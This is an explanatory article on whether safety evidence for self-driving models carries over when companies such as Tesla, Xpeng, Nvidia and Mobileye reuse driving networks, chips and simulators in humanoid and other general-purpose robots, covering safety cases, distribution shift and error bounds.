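# Reusing Self-Driving Models in General-Purpose Robots: What Happens to the Safety Assumptions

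## How a self-driving system works and why it is judged safe

A self-driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle without a human driver. Several companies that build such systems are reusing their software in general-purpose robots, which are meant to do many different tasks in places built for people. Suppose one of these companies takes a network that brakes for a person ahead and installs it in a humanoid, one kind of general-purpose robot, whose task is to hand that person a cup. For the car, the person is an obstacle, and slowing down or stopping is nearly always right. The humanoid has to approach the person to hand over the cup. If the network keeps its road behaviour, the robot stops a metre or two short and can't complete the task. If engineers retrain the network to approach people, they remove the behaviour that made the car safe, and the car's test results no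 longer show how the robot will behave.

Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, already uses camera-based perception that shares parts of its design with the company's driving software, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). How much of the car's safety carries over to the robot depends on how the car makes decisions and on the evidence behind claims that it is safe.

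### One braking decision in two designs

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb thirty metres ahead of a self-driving car, the car's response depends on its stack, which is all the software and computing hardware a machine uses to turn sensor input into movement.

In a modular stack, separately built programs handle the event in sequence, usually in the order Nebot and Berrio Perez give. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. A localisation module compares this data with a stored map to work out exactly where the car is. The perception module finds the pedestrian and estimates their position and speed. The prediction module forecasts where they will walk over the next several seconds, and the planning module chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of them. The control layer then converts the plan into commands for the steering,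 throttle and brakes.

An engineer can read what passes between these modules. If the car brakes late, the logs show whether perception missed the pedestrian or the planner miscalculated the gap. But an error in one module can also cause errors in the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the example of a misread traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Information is also lost between modules. A perception module typically passes on only a box and a label, so the planner may receive a pedestrian's position but not the fact that they are staring at a phone. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a team can tune its perception module for detection scores that have little to do with how well the car plans.

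An end-to-end model uses one trained network to map sensor input to action, without separately built perception and planning modules. Kapse describes an early example, a 1989 system called ALVINN, which used a hidden layer of 29 units to turn a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a laser range reading into a steering direction. Tesla moved its driving software to a single network in 2024, and Nebot and Berrio Perez say this eliminated thousands of lines of hand-written rules. In a talk quoted by Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the modular approach had been much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

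An end-to-end car does not need code that tells it to brake for pedestrians. It learns to brake through training, which Nebot and Berrio Perez describe as two stages. In the first stage, imitation learning, the network learns to predict how human drivers steered and controlled speed in recorded footage. It does well on ordinary scenes but badly on rare ones, which seldom appear in the recordings. Guan and colleagues explain that once the car drifts slightly from what a human would have done, it enters situations that the recordings seldom contain, so one error leads to another. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the network acts, often in simulation, and is rewarded for outcomes such as wider safety margins and smoother speed changes.

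A self-driving system's driving policy is the part that turns sensor data into a path, or into steering and speed commands. In a modular stack this is mainly the planner, while in an end-to-end model the policy is spread through the whole network and mixed with its other functions. The end-to-end model's response to a person ahead combines what human drivers did on roads with what engineers chose to reward there. Because no separate component produces that response, nobody can remove a "keep away from people" rule and replace it with "approach gently".

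The two designs overlap. Many systems called end-to-end still compute objects, maps and forecasts as intermediate steps, as Guan and colleagues point out, but their developers train these steps together to serve the final plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a mixture. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, a decoder turns the result into candidate paths, and learning signals can pass through the whole chain during training. A separate onboard layer then tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and intervenes if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a different safeguard at Nvidia, where a learned policy runs beside a conventional rule-based stack that takes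 over when confidence in the learned policy drops.

Some of the car's safety comes from these checkers, which encode traffic law and vehicle physics. A company that moved only the network into a kitchen robot would lose that protection. Moving the checker too would not help much, because a kitchen has no traffic law to check against.

### Language and simulation

Both industries now also use embodied foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to control physical machines. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is an embodied foundation model that takes images and text and outputs actions. For example, a VLA in a car may take a route instruction and output a path along the road, while one in a humanoid may take the instruction "hand her the cup" and output a set of joint movements. A VLA can replace the driving policy or nearly the entire stack. The survey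 *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still lists matching symbolic reasoning to continuous control as a core unsolved problem.

Waymo is more cautious about using language models. It uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to supply hints about unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead, and the car should turn round or take another route even if the lane is physically clear. Waymo found such models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to work alone, so a faster part of the system does the driving.

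A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what the machine will observe after a given action. The planner can use it to compare possible moves before the car makes one, but much of its value is in training and testing. Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive 3D environments, and uses it to simulate events that a fleet would almost never record, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

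Simulation of this kind allows a closed-loop test, in which the model's actions change what it sees next. If the simulated car brakes, the traffic behind it reacts. An open-loop test only compares the model's outputs with recorded ones. Waymo likens it to stepping into a video replay where the other cars don't react to the driver. Closed-loop results are better evidence, but they are only as good as the simulator. Engineers who have checked a world model against real traffic know something about its errors in traffic, but they would have to check separately how well it predicts hot tea in a tilting cup.

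### Safety belongs to a system in a stated use

A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are neither safe nor unsafe on their own. If the weights that stopped the car for the pedestrian were put in a lorry that needs twice the distance to stop, the same command at the same moment may end in a collision. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a panel of automotive and robotics engineers, argues that a capable algorithm does not guarantee a safe product. Safety also depends on the hardware, the operating limits, what the people nearby are expected to do, and how the organisation handles updates.

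Companies rarely move a network to a new machine unchanged. They fine-tune it, or train it further on data from that machine. This alters the network's weights and so its behaviour, and Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) conclude in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that it makes all earlier proofs and validations obsolete. That seems right in that the old results can no longer stand as proof, but they may still help engineers decide which failures to look for first. Ullrich and colleagues also observe that a learned system's assumptions lie in its architecture and training data, while the test data reflect assumptions about where the system may operate. Nobody may ever have written these assumptions down, so it is easy to carry them into a robot without noticing.

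Developers write a safety case. The safety engineer Philip Koopman defines this in his slides as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting (Koopman, 2025). Both the use and the setting change when the network moves from the car to the humanoid.

A car's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as places, speeds and weather, in which its automated system is designed to work. Under the University of York's guidance, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, developers should show that the vehicle is safe inside those conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then hands over to a human driver or reaches a safe state by itself.

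That safe state, called the minimal risk condition, is a stable state, usually a stop, that a system enters when it cannot continue safely. Where and how the vehicle stops depends on the situation. In Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, a motorway car with a minor sensor fault might pull on to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once. For cars, the end state is much the same either way. Under draft guidance for the United Nations vehicle rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a car is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on.

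Safety engineers also separate two sources of harm. Functional safety is protection against harm caused by faults in electronics and software, such as a camera that freezes on an old image. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, is protection against harm caused by a system that has no fault but whose design or performance is inadequate for the situation. If a working camera and a working network together mistake a crouching child for a bag, that is a SOTIF problem. So is a humanoid robot with no fault that presses a hot cup into a person's hand before the hand has closed. When a network trained for driving is reused in a home robot, most problems are likely to come from inadequate design or performance rather than from faults.

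In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, performs at least as well as a competent human driver and complies with traffic rules. They must also keep monitoring it after deployment. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An approach based on argument and evidence could in principle suit any machine, but the requirements to match a competent driver and obey traffic rules apply only to driving.

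### Six assumptions behind the car's safety case

A case of this kind for a car leans on six assumptions:

1. The scenes are familiar and the body is fixed. The car meets roads that resemble its training and test data, and its embodiment (its sensors, joints, size, weight and ways of moving) stays the same.
2. Everyone shares the same traffic rules. Software can predict other road users because they mostly keep to lanes, signals and rights of way, and some formal definitions of safe driving, such as Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), assume that they behave reasonably.
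3. Stopping is a safe response. When something goes wrong, a car that has come to rest in a suitable place has usually reduced the danger.
4. Operating conditions and tasks have bounds. The developer can list the roads, speeds and weather, and the task is always to drive somewhere.
5. There is a large record of exposure. Waymo has passed 200 million driverless miles, enough to compare its crash rates with those of human drivers.
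6. The standards were written for this kind of machine. The new UN regulation, for instance, covers listed categories of motor vehicle, and a humanoid belongs to none of them.

These assumptions hold only roughly, even on the road. A car stopped in a live motorway lane is in danger, and Li and colleagues note that a human or automated driver may have to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. But the assumptions hold well enough for engineers to identify the exceptions and test them.

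How many of the safety assumptions still hold in a robot depends on the robot. A wheeled delivery robot on a pavement is fairly similar to a car. It stays upright when the power goes off, can keep to streets its operator has mapped, and has only one job. Its cameras also capture many of the things that appear in driving data, such as pedestrians, kerbs and parked cars. But it loses some of the car's protection, because pavements have no lanes and a robot that stops on a dropped kerb can leave a wheelchair user stuck in the road.

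A humanoid robot in a home differs far more from a self-driving car. It may fall if its motors cut out, and it has no equivalent of traffic rules to determine who goes first through a kitchen door. Its owner can ask for almost anything, and some of its tasks require touching people. A warehouse robot falls between the two, partly because its operator controls the building. Li and colleagues suggest that a robot's operating boundaries might cover the layout of the workspace, the objects it handles and how close people come, and they judge well-bounded systems generally easier to validate. A warehouse manager can mark out aisles and keep visitors away from them, which a family is unlikely to do in its kitchen.

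## What companies move from cars to robots

A carmaker can put much of its driving technology into a robot without copying the network that drives the car. For example, it might install the car's chip and train a new network to run on it. Companies advertise both this and copying the trained network as shared technology, but only copying transfers what the network learned about people and obstacles.

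### Eight layers of a driving system

Chips and sensors are the easiest layers to reuse. Records of chip failures in cars help engineers estimate how often the same chip will fail in a humanoid, but not how the robot will behave around people. A car's camera sits at a fixed height and faces the road. The same camera on a humanoid's head sways with each step, and the robot's own hands often block its view. A robot that handles objects also benefits from touch sensors, which a driving system has little use for.

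Engineers can take the perception network from a modular self-driving stack and retrain it to recognize cups and door handles. This is much harder with an end-to-end model, because perception and the driving policy share one network.

The car's learned behaviour is stored in its trained weights, which a robot running "the same model" may or may not share. If the two networks share only an architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections, the robot's network starts with no driving behaviour, and none of the car's test results apply to it. If the company copies the car's weights and fine-tunes them on robot data, the robot starts with the car's driving behaviour, and nobody knows in advance which parts of it will remain after the new training. A company may also train one network on data from both machines, as the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi did with MiMo-Embodied, a model it published in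 November 2025. If such a network also drives cars, adding robot data changes the car's behaviour too, and the company has to test the car again.

A training pipeline is the set of tools for collecting, selecting and labelling data and for training networks on it. If a company uses its driving pipeline to train a network only on robot data, the network will have no driving behaviour. The company can reuse its driving simulator to the extent that it can predict the robot's surroundings and the effects of the robot's actions.

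Formal safety rules such as RSS are formulas that engineers can apply outside the network, so a company could move them without moving any learned behaviour, provided their assumptions still hold. The safety process is how engineers look for hazards, record evidence and decide on a release. It probably transfers best, but engineers have to repeat it on the robot to get any evidence about the robot.

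### Tesla's driving network and simulator

In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk for a workshop at the computer vision conference ICCV, Elluswamy (2025) said that Tesla's self-driving technology "transfers most seamlessly to other forms of robots".

The driving network he described takes in video from seven or eight cameras, the route and the car's speed. Thirty seconds of this input comes to roughly two billion tokens, the units of data that the network processes. The network reduces them to about two, the next steering command and the next acceleration. A humanoid has to command dozens of joints, and the right movement of a finger depends partly on forces that a camera can't measure directly. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), presented at another workshop in June 2026, grouped cars and humanoids together as machines that turn high-dimensional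 sensor data into low-dimensional actions, but that description fits a car's controls better than a humanoid's hands.

Elluswamy offered evidence for one layer, Tesla's simulator, which is a world model. Tesla builds it by swapping the driving policy's inputs and outputs, so the network takes past camera views and an action and generates the video the cameras would record next. Both networks can learn from the same recordings. The simulator doesn't need examples of good driving, because it also has to predict what follows from a bad move.

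Tesla then runs the two networks together in closed-loop tests. In one example from the 2026 talk, a car passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. Engineers reran the scene with newer software, and the car left more room. They can also alter a recording, for instance by making a vehicle on an ordinary motorway cut in front of the car.

Elluswamy showed generated video of Optimus walking through a Tesla factory, turning left or right as the action input changed. In 2025 he said the simulator was the same neural network used for the cars, with "just some more data added from Optimus". This implies that the same weights simulated both the cars and the robot, which is a more specific claim than that the technology transfers.

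Walking down a factory aisle is the part of a humanoid's work that most resembles driving. A camera moves through a scene, and the network has to redraw the walls and shelves from the new position. Neither talk included generated video of Optimus picking anything up. Simulating that would require predicting whether a cup slips or cracks in the robot's grip. Elluswamy gave no error rates for the Optimus version, so the clips don't show whether a policy that succeeds in the simulator would succeed in the factory.

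Tesla has been vaguer about the driving policy. On its July 2026 earnings call, Tesla (2026) told investors that Optimus follows the same end-to-end strategy as Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software, and that the same team works on both. Both statements are compatible with Optimus using completely new weights, as is the overlap in perception design that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe. In its recruitment material, *AI & Robotics*, Tesla says it needs to build software for the robot's balance, navigation, perception and interaction with the physical world.

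Tesla needs new data even to move its driving models from one car to another. The Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, is meant to run the same models as the Model Y, but its chassis is new. According to Dolphin Research's summary of the July call, Tesla has been collecting data specific to that chassis before expanding the fleet, using cars retrofitted with a steering wheel and pedals. Moving the models to Optimus is a far larger change, because the Cybercab, like the Model Y, has four wheels and needs only steering and speed commands.

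Tesla plans to fit its Optimus robot with its AI5 chip around April 2027. Elluswamy explained that in the car, two chips with separate power supplies each run a copy of the networks and check each other, and if one fails, the other can keep driving. He described this arrangement only for cars. A robot with only one such chip would not have the same protection.

### Tesla's plan to collect robot data

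Tesla was more cautious on its October 2026 earnings call. The company is still working through problems with the robot's AI architecture, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, an article on the news site Electrek. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the driving network is finished and needs only small adjustments.

Tesla also told investors that it has no fleet of robots collecting data as its cars do. In June, Elluswamy said that 1.3 million vehicles had its driving software and that more than 10 billion miles had been driven on it. Car owners produce this data on their ordinary trips. When they drive manually, the car records the camera view and what the driver did with the wheel and pedals, so each moment is already a training example for driving a car. Software on the car can also pick out rare events that Tesla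 could hardly stage, such as a vehicle spinning on a wet motorway.

Tesla plans to start training Optimus with data from people, including observations of factory workers doing their jobs, internet videos of everyday and industrial tasks, and a small number of high-quality demonstrations from a dedicated team. Elluswamy argued that Optimus can learn from all of this because its body is humanlike, and he called any remaining differences between its body and a human's minor. Those differences may still matter for safety. A video of a worker tightening a bolt contains no joint commands for Optimus and no direct record of how hard the worker gripped the tool. Tesla has to infer both, and an error in grip force could bruise someone's hand as well as ruin a bolt.

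Tesla intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise in what it calls the Optimus Academy. After initial training on human data, they will practise at length in simulation and in the real world, according to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026), a Chinese report on the October call. This stage is reinforcement learning, as it is for the driving network. Tesla planned to use the first robots off the line in the Academy for data collection and further development, as quoted in EV Wire's *tesla q2 2026 earnings results* (2026).

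If 20,000 robots each practised for 20 hours a day, they would log roughly 146 million hours in a year. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the cars' ten billion miles equal about 330 million hours, so the Academy could in principle match that total in a little over two years. The robots would have to withstand that schedule, though, and Musk said in October that Tesla still has to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use.

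The hours would also differ in kind, because Tesla will choose the Academy's tasks and surroundings, whereas drivers took their cars wherever they were going. Engineers can learn little about how a robot will behave in a kitchen with a toddler on the floor from thousands of hours of towel folding in a training hall.

Tesla's current robots don't generalise across tasks, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), which relays a September report by the technology news site The Information. Tesla was building several hundred a week in August and used most of them for testing, training and data collection. Those working in its factories stayed in tightly controlled, supervised areas and ran programs for specific tasks. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Musk's statement to investors in July that no company's humanoid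 could yet do generalised tasks.

A robot programmed for one job in a supervised area does not test whether a driving model carries over to robots. Tesla may soon offer better evidence. In October, Musk promised to release, within a month or two, a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that he said at the 3 December meeting that he expected Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027.

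### Shared names, chips and base models

Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker, uses the same names for the technology in its cars and in its humanoid robot, IRON. At its AI Day in November 2025, the company presented VLA 2.0, a model that turns camera images into actions without first describing the scene in words. Xpeng said the model could control cars, robots and flying cars. It also said that IRON carries three Xpeng-designed Turing chips, the same number as some versions of its cars.

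IRON and the car clearly share hardware, but it is less clear whether they share a model. Xpeng described IRON's software as a combination of a VLA, a vision-language model and a further model for planning tasks, so the robot has at least one component that the car's driving policy lacks. The outputs must also differ, because a path along a road can't control a robot's joints. The two could still share weights in the earlier parts of the network, which interpret images, or they could share only an architecture that Xpeng trained twice on different data. The announcement is consistent with both possibilities.

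Xpeng could test whether driving data helps its humanoid, IRON, by training two copies of the robot's network on the same robot data, one starting from the car's weights and one starting without them. Its engineers would need to compare the copies' failures as well as their overall performance, since a network may recognise doorways better because of its driving history and still keep too far from people. Lambert judges Xpeng to be at least as far along as Tesla with its humanoid, and lists hands, durability and AI as unsolved problems for both.

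In January 2026 the chip company Nvidia described its driving model, Alpamayo, and its humanoid robot model, GR00T N1.6, as both building on Cosmos Reason, its general model for reasoning about physical scenes. Neither was built from the other, so a good road-test result for Alpamayo is evidence about weights that the humanoid doesn't use, even though both models started from related training. A flaw in Cosmos Reason could appear in both models, which gives engineers who find a perception error in the car a reason to check for it in the humanoid.

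### Mobileye's safety rules and Mentee's robot

Tesla's claims centre on networks and simulation, while Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, puts more weight on safety rules and engineering methods. In January 2026 Mobileye announced a $900 million agreement to buy Mentee Robotics, a four-year-old humanoid robot company (Mobileye, 2026). Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, had co-founded Mentee, chaired it and held a significant stake in it. He took no part in the board's decision.

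Mobileye said that cars and humanoids rely on a common stack, from perception and world modelling to planning and control. For the humanoid, it offered its formal safety models, including RSS, along with its redundancy designs, computing infrastructure for training and experience with safety standards. Mobileye intended the safety technologies to provide a basis for "defining, verifying, and enforcing safe behavior".

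RSS sets rules for safe distance and right of way in traffic, so its usefulness to a humanoid depends on whether someone can write equivalent rules for a kitchen or a warehouse. The announcement contained no such rules. It showed two Mentee robots moving 32 boxes between racks, which demonstrated handling and stability but had no visible connection to Mobileye's driving software.

Mentee had developed its robot separately and trained it only in simulation. Under the plan, it will remain an independent unit within Mobileye. Mobileye also expects some transfer from the robot to the car. It hopes Mentee's VLA work and methods for moving skills from simulation to reality will help Mobileye's driving system handle rare situations.

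Eight months later, Mobileye (2026) published an article on its work in cars and robots that shows the differences more clearly. It presented RSS as the foundation of its safety architecture "for automotive applications" and named no equivalent for the humanoid. It described its driving system as modular, with separate components for separate tasks, and Mentee's humanoid as a single integrated system. For driving, a tool called Meteor searches for rare situations that expose weaknesses, and another called Genario generates training scenarios from them. The humanoid instead learns a new task from a few human demonstrations.

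Mobileye may still plan to use RSS in robots. The article is a general introduction, and the phrase may only describe where the company uses RSS today. But the phrase makes the "common stack" look more like a list of problems that both machines have to solve than shared software. If the safety argument for Mobileye's cars is to cover Mentee's robot, the company will have to write down what counts as safe for a robot that learned its task from a few demonstrations.

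Mobileye expected the first trials at customers' sites during 2026 and series production in 2028. It could use those trials to test such rules, since a warehouse is closer than a home to the orderly conditions that RSS assumes.

### Claims and evidence by layer

| Layer | Company | Claim of reuse | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tesla | Optimus will get the AI5 chip around April 2027 | A plan reported by Lambert |
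| Chips | Xpeng | IRON and some versions of its cars each use three Turing chips | Published specifications |
| Sensors | Tesla | Both machines turn camera images into actions | Cameras on both machines; no evidence that vision alone is enough for safe contact |
| Perception networks | Tesla | Optimus shares parts of the car's perception design | A description of the design, with no comparison of weights |
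| Trained weights | Tesla | Driving technology transfers to Optimus | No demonstration of the driving policy's weights in the robot |
| Trained weights | Xpeng | VLA 2.0 can drive both cars and robots | An announcement that fits either shared weights or a shared architecture |
| Trained weights | Nvidia | The driving and humanoid models build on the same base model | Descriptions of each model; no transfer from car to robot |
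| Training pipeline | Tesla | The same end-to-end strategy and team | A separate data plan for the robot, described by Tesla |
| Training pipeline | Mobileye | Mentee will use its training infrastructure | Different learning methods, described by Mobileye |
| Simulator | Tesla | The same network, with Optimus data added | Generated video of walking and turning, shown by Elluswamy |
| Formal safety rules | Mobileye | RSS can help make humanoids safe | No robot version in either the January or the September publication |
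| Safety process | Mobileye | Redundancy designs and experience with safety standards | A statement of intent by Mobileye |

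## Changes in the scene and the body: distribution shift in perception and control

Moving a car's network into a humanoid changes both the scenes it processes and the body it controls. How much of the old test evidence still applies depends on whether the move changes only the network's inputs or also the correct response to them.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Let x stand for what the network receives, such as the last few seconds of camera images, and y for the correct response. P describes the road data and Q the robot's data. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct response to any given input stays the same:

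P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

Suppose a humanoid is walking down a dim corridor when someone steps out of a doorway. The image is unlike anything in the road recordings, because the person is backlit, very close and cut off at the knees. The right response is still to stop or go round them. If the network fails here, it has probably failed to recognise the person, and training it on more images of people in corridors should help.

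Under concept shift, the correct response to the same input changes:

P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x)

The person waiting for a cup is an example of this, since a car should stay where it is and the humanoid should move closer. Better perception wouldn't help, because a network could recognise the person perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

The kind of shift depends partly on what engineers count as input. If they add the instruction "hand her the cup" to x, the robot's input no longer matches any input from the road, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. VLAs take instructions as text, so in principle they can tell the two situations apart. But driving data contain no examples of that instruction, so the network has to learn the response from robot data. With few such examples, it may give the words too little weight and respond to the image as a car would.

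### A bound on the error after the move

In 2010 the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a trained classifier can do when its data change. The basic version covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to brake. Let h be the trained network, εP(h) the share of road inputs it gets wrong and εQ(h) the share of robot inputs it gets wrong. Leaving out the corrections for limited sample sizes, the bound is:

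εQ(h) ≤ εP(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The first term on the right is the error on the road, which the company has already measured. The second depends on how different the two sets of inputs are to networks of this type. To define d, take any two such networks and compare how often they disagree on road inputs with how often they disagree on robot inputs. The largest gap for any pair, doubled, is d. The last term is the lowest combined error that any single network of this type could achieve on both sets:

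λ = min over h′ of [εP(h′) + εQ(h′)]

A company can estimate d from unlabelled footage by training a classifier to tell road video apart from video recorded by the robot's head camera. The worse the classifier performs, the smaller d is likely to be. But estimating λ requires labels for what the robot should have done in each frame, because εQ is an error rate and can't be measured without the correct answers.

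In an extreme case, the car and the robot receive exactly the same images, so d is zero, but 10% of the images show a person for whom the car should stop and the robot should approach. Any network that gives one answer per image is wrong about each of those people for either the car or the robot, so λ is at least 0.1. A network that is always right for the car would make the wrong decision on 10% of the robot's inputs, and even a million hours of unlabelled footage wouldn't reveal these errors.

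The bound is an upper limit on the error rate, so a high value doesn't prove that the robot will fail. It is also close to useless for raw images, because almost any classifier can tell a motorway from a kitchen. Half of d is then close to 1, and the bound allows any error rate. In practice, the bound is useful for showing what evidence is missing, which is labelled examples of correct robot behaviour.

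### Perception in a room

Driving perception has to detect small, distant objects. A camera with 3,840 pixels across a 120-degree view has 32 pixels per degree, so a pedestrian half a metre wide at 100 metres is only about nine pixels wide. The handle of a cup at arm's length is around thirty pixels wide. The robot therefore has plenty of pixels, but it must locate objects far more precisely than a car does. If a car's network places a parked van ten centimetres too far to the left, it rarely matters, but the same error makes a robot's hand miss the cup or knock it over. A lens focused for the road may also blur everything within the robot's reach.

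A network trained with a car's fixed camera can learn to judge distance from how low something appears in the picture, but this works badly when the camera is on a robot's head, which can nod. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the ground and the network doesn't account for a downward tilt of two degrees, a point on the floor three metres away will seem about 28 centimetres further away. The method fails for a cup on a table because it only works for objects on the floor. Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs*, point out that driving models learn this geometry implicitly, from only a few camera layouts. With a different layout, a model may recognise everything in view but plan its path in the wrong place.

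A car's bonnet covers the same part of every frame, so engineers can mask it out, but a robot's hands tend to hide an object just as the fingers reach it. Many robots have extra cameras on their wrists for this reason, but these cameras are another thing that can differ between robots. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock et al., 2026) reports that the best VLAs rarely work on a new robot without further training, even if only the gripper or the position of the wrist camera has changed.

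Glass is a problem for both self-driving cars and general-purpose robots because a lidar beam can pass through it or bounce off at an angle. On the road, most glass is part of a vehicle or building that the sensor can detect anyway, but in a kitchen, the robot may need to pick up a glass object. Road users are also easy to separate in an image because they keep their distance from one another, while objects in a drawer touch and overlap.

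The objects to recognise also change. The widely used driving dataset nuScenes scores object detectors on ten categories, including cars, pedestrians, traffic cones and barriers, but not kitchen hazards such as knives or pans of hot oil. Adding categories is routine, but how a robot should treat an object also depends on its task. A driving system can treat nearly every solid object in its path as something to avoid. A robot has to avoid a cup while reaching past it for the kettle, then may have to grasp the same cup a minute later. The image may be identical both times while the correct interpretation changes, so this is concept shift within perception.

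In *What Transfers in Navigation?*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a change similar to moving from roads to rooms. They trained policies to guide a ground robot to a goal in digital reconstructions of indoor and outdoor places. A policy trained only outdoors succeeded on 89% of outdoor tasks but only 24% of indoor ones, despite having about ten times as much training data as the indoor policy. The indoor policy succeeded on 94% of indoor tasks and 68% of outdoor ones. The paths in the two datasets also differ in length and shape, so poor perception may not explain the whole drop. A policy trained on both datasets succeeded on 97% of indoor tasks and 94% of outdoor ones, outperforming each specialized policy in the setting it was trained for.

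### Occupancy and the limits of free space

Developers of self-driving cars partly address the problem of short category lists with occupancy prediction, in which the network divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and estimates whether each one contains something solid. The car can then avoid a sofa on the motorway without having a category for sofas. This approach should carry over to robots better than a list of road users does, because a robot that is only walking across a room also needs to know where solid objects are.

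However, the cells would have to be smaller. Driving benchmarks often use cells about 40 centimetres wide, large enough to hold both a cup and the hand reaching for it. A room four metres square and two and a half metres high would contain 625 cells of that size, or 40 million one-centimetre cells.

Even a perfect map of free space would not be enough for manipulation. A car has to stay inside the free cells, but a robot that followed the same rule could never pick anything up. The map also doesn't show whether a cup is full, whether its handle is cracked or whether the drawer behind it slides. And some free space is off limits, such as the air just above a lit hob. Some methods go further than occupancy and mark where a robot should touch an object. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, notes that these methods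 still don't determine how a particular robot should approach that spot or keep hold once it gets there.

### From a path to joints and forces

A car's plan is a line on the ground with a speed attached, and a walking robot's route can take the same form. Kong and colleagues rely on this in their model, NaviBridge, which outputs five points on a flat plane for every machine it guides, including cars, drones and ground robots. It expresses each step as a multiple of a standard length, which is 30 centimetres for an indoor robot and 3.5 metres for a car. The network learns the shape of the path, and separate software on each machine turns the path into movement. The standard length is therefore critical for safety, because if an engineer left the car's value in an indoor robot, every planned step would be almost twelve times too long.

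Most of a humanoid's work doesn't fit this format. For a given path and speed, a car has roughly one correct steering angle. A humanoid has dozens of joints, and many combinations of joint angles put the hand in the same place. Some of these combinations also make an elbow hit a cabinet door or shift the robot's weight beyond its feet, so the hand's path alone doesn't determine which combination is safe.

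Robot developers are also looking for a common format for manipulation. *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026), from Xiaomi's robotics team and the University of Macau, notes that the same movement may be recorded as a change in hand position in one dataset, as joint commands in another and as the motion of a human hand in a third. The team's model predicts how the wrist and the point of grasp will move as seen from the camera, and a second component uses the particular robot's geometry to convert that prediction into joint commands. One set of weights, trained on data from robots, simulators and people's hands, completed 98.3% of tasks on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and 62.0% on a set for a simulated humanoid. Driving recordings contain no wrists or grasps, so they are of little use for this part of the problem.

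They provide even less information about force. In normal use a car touches only the road, and any other contact is a crash. A robot has to touch things constantly, and the same command can produce very different forces on different bodies, as Domae and colleagues emphasise. Suppose a hand meets a surface five millimetres earlier than the network predicted. An arm that yields like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre presses with 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water. A stiffer arm, at 20,000 newtons per metre, presses with 100 newtons. The image and the command are the same in both cases, so a network can't learn the difference from video.

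### How small errors build up

In imitation learning, one error can lead to another. In 2010 the roboticists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how quickly these errors can accumulate. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is still in familiar situations. The task has T steps, and each bad step adds 1 to the total loss.

If the policy recovers from every mistake at once, the expected cost is εT, which is proportional to the length of the task. If it never recovers, a mistake at step t spoils that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Summed over every step where the first mistake could happen, the expected cost is at most about εT²/2. In general, the policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most εT², a bound that grows with the square of the task's length.

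With an error rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the linear formula gives one bad step. The quadratic formula gives 0.001 × 1,000², or 1,000 bad steps, which is the entire task. The number of bad steps can't exceed the total number of steps, so for any longer task at this error rate, the quadratic bound equals the length of the task.

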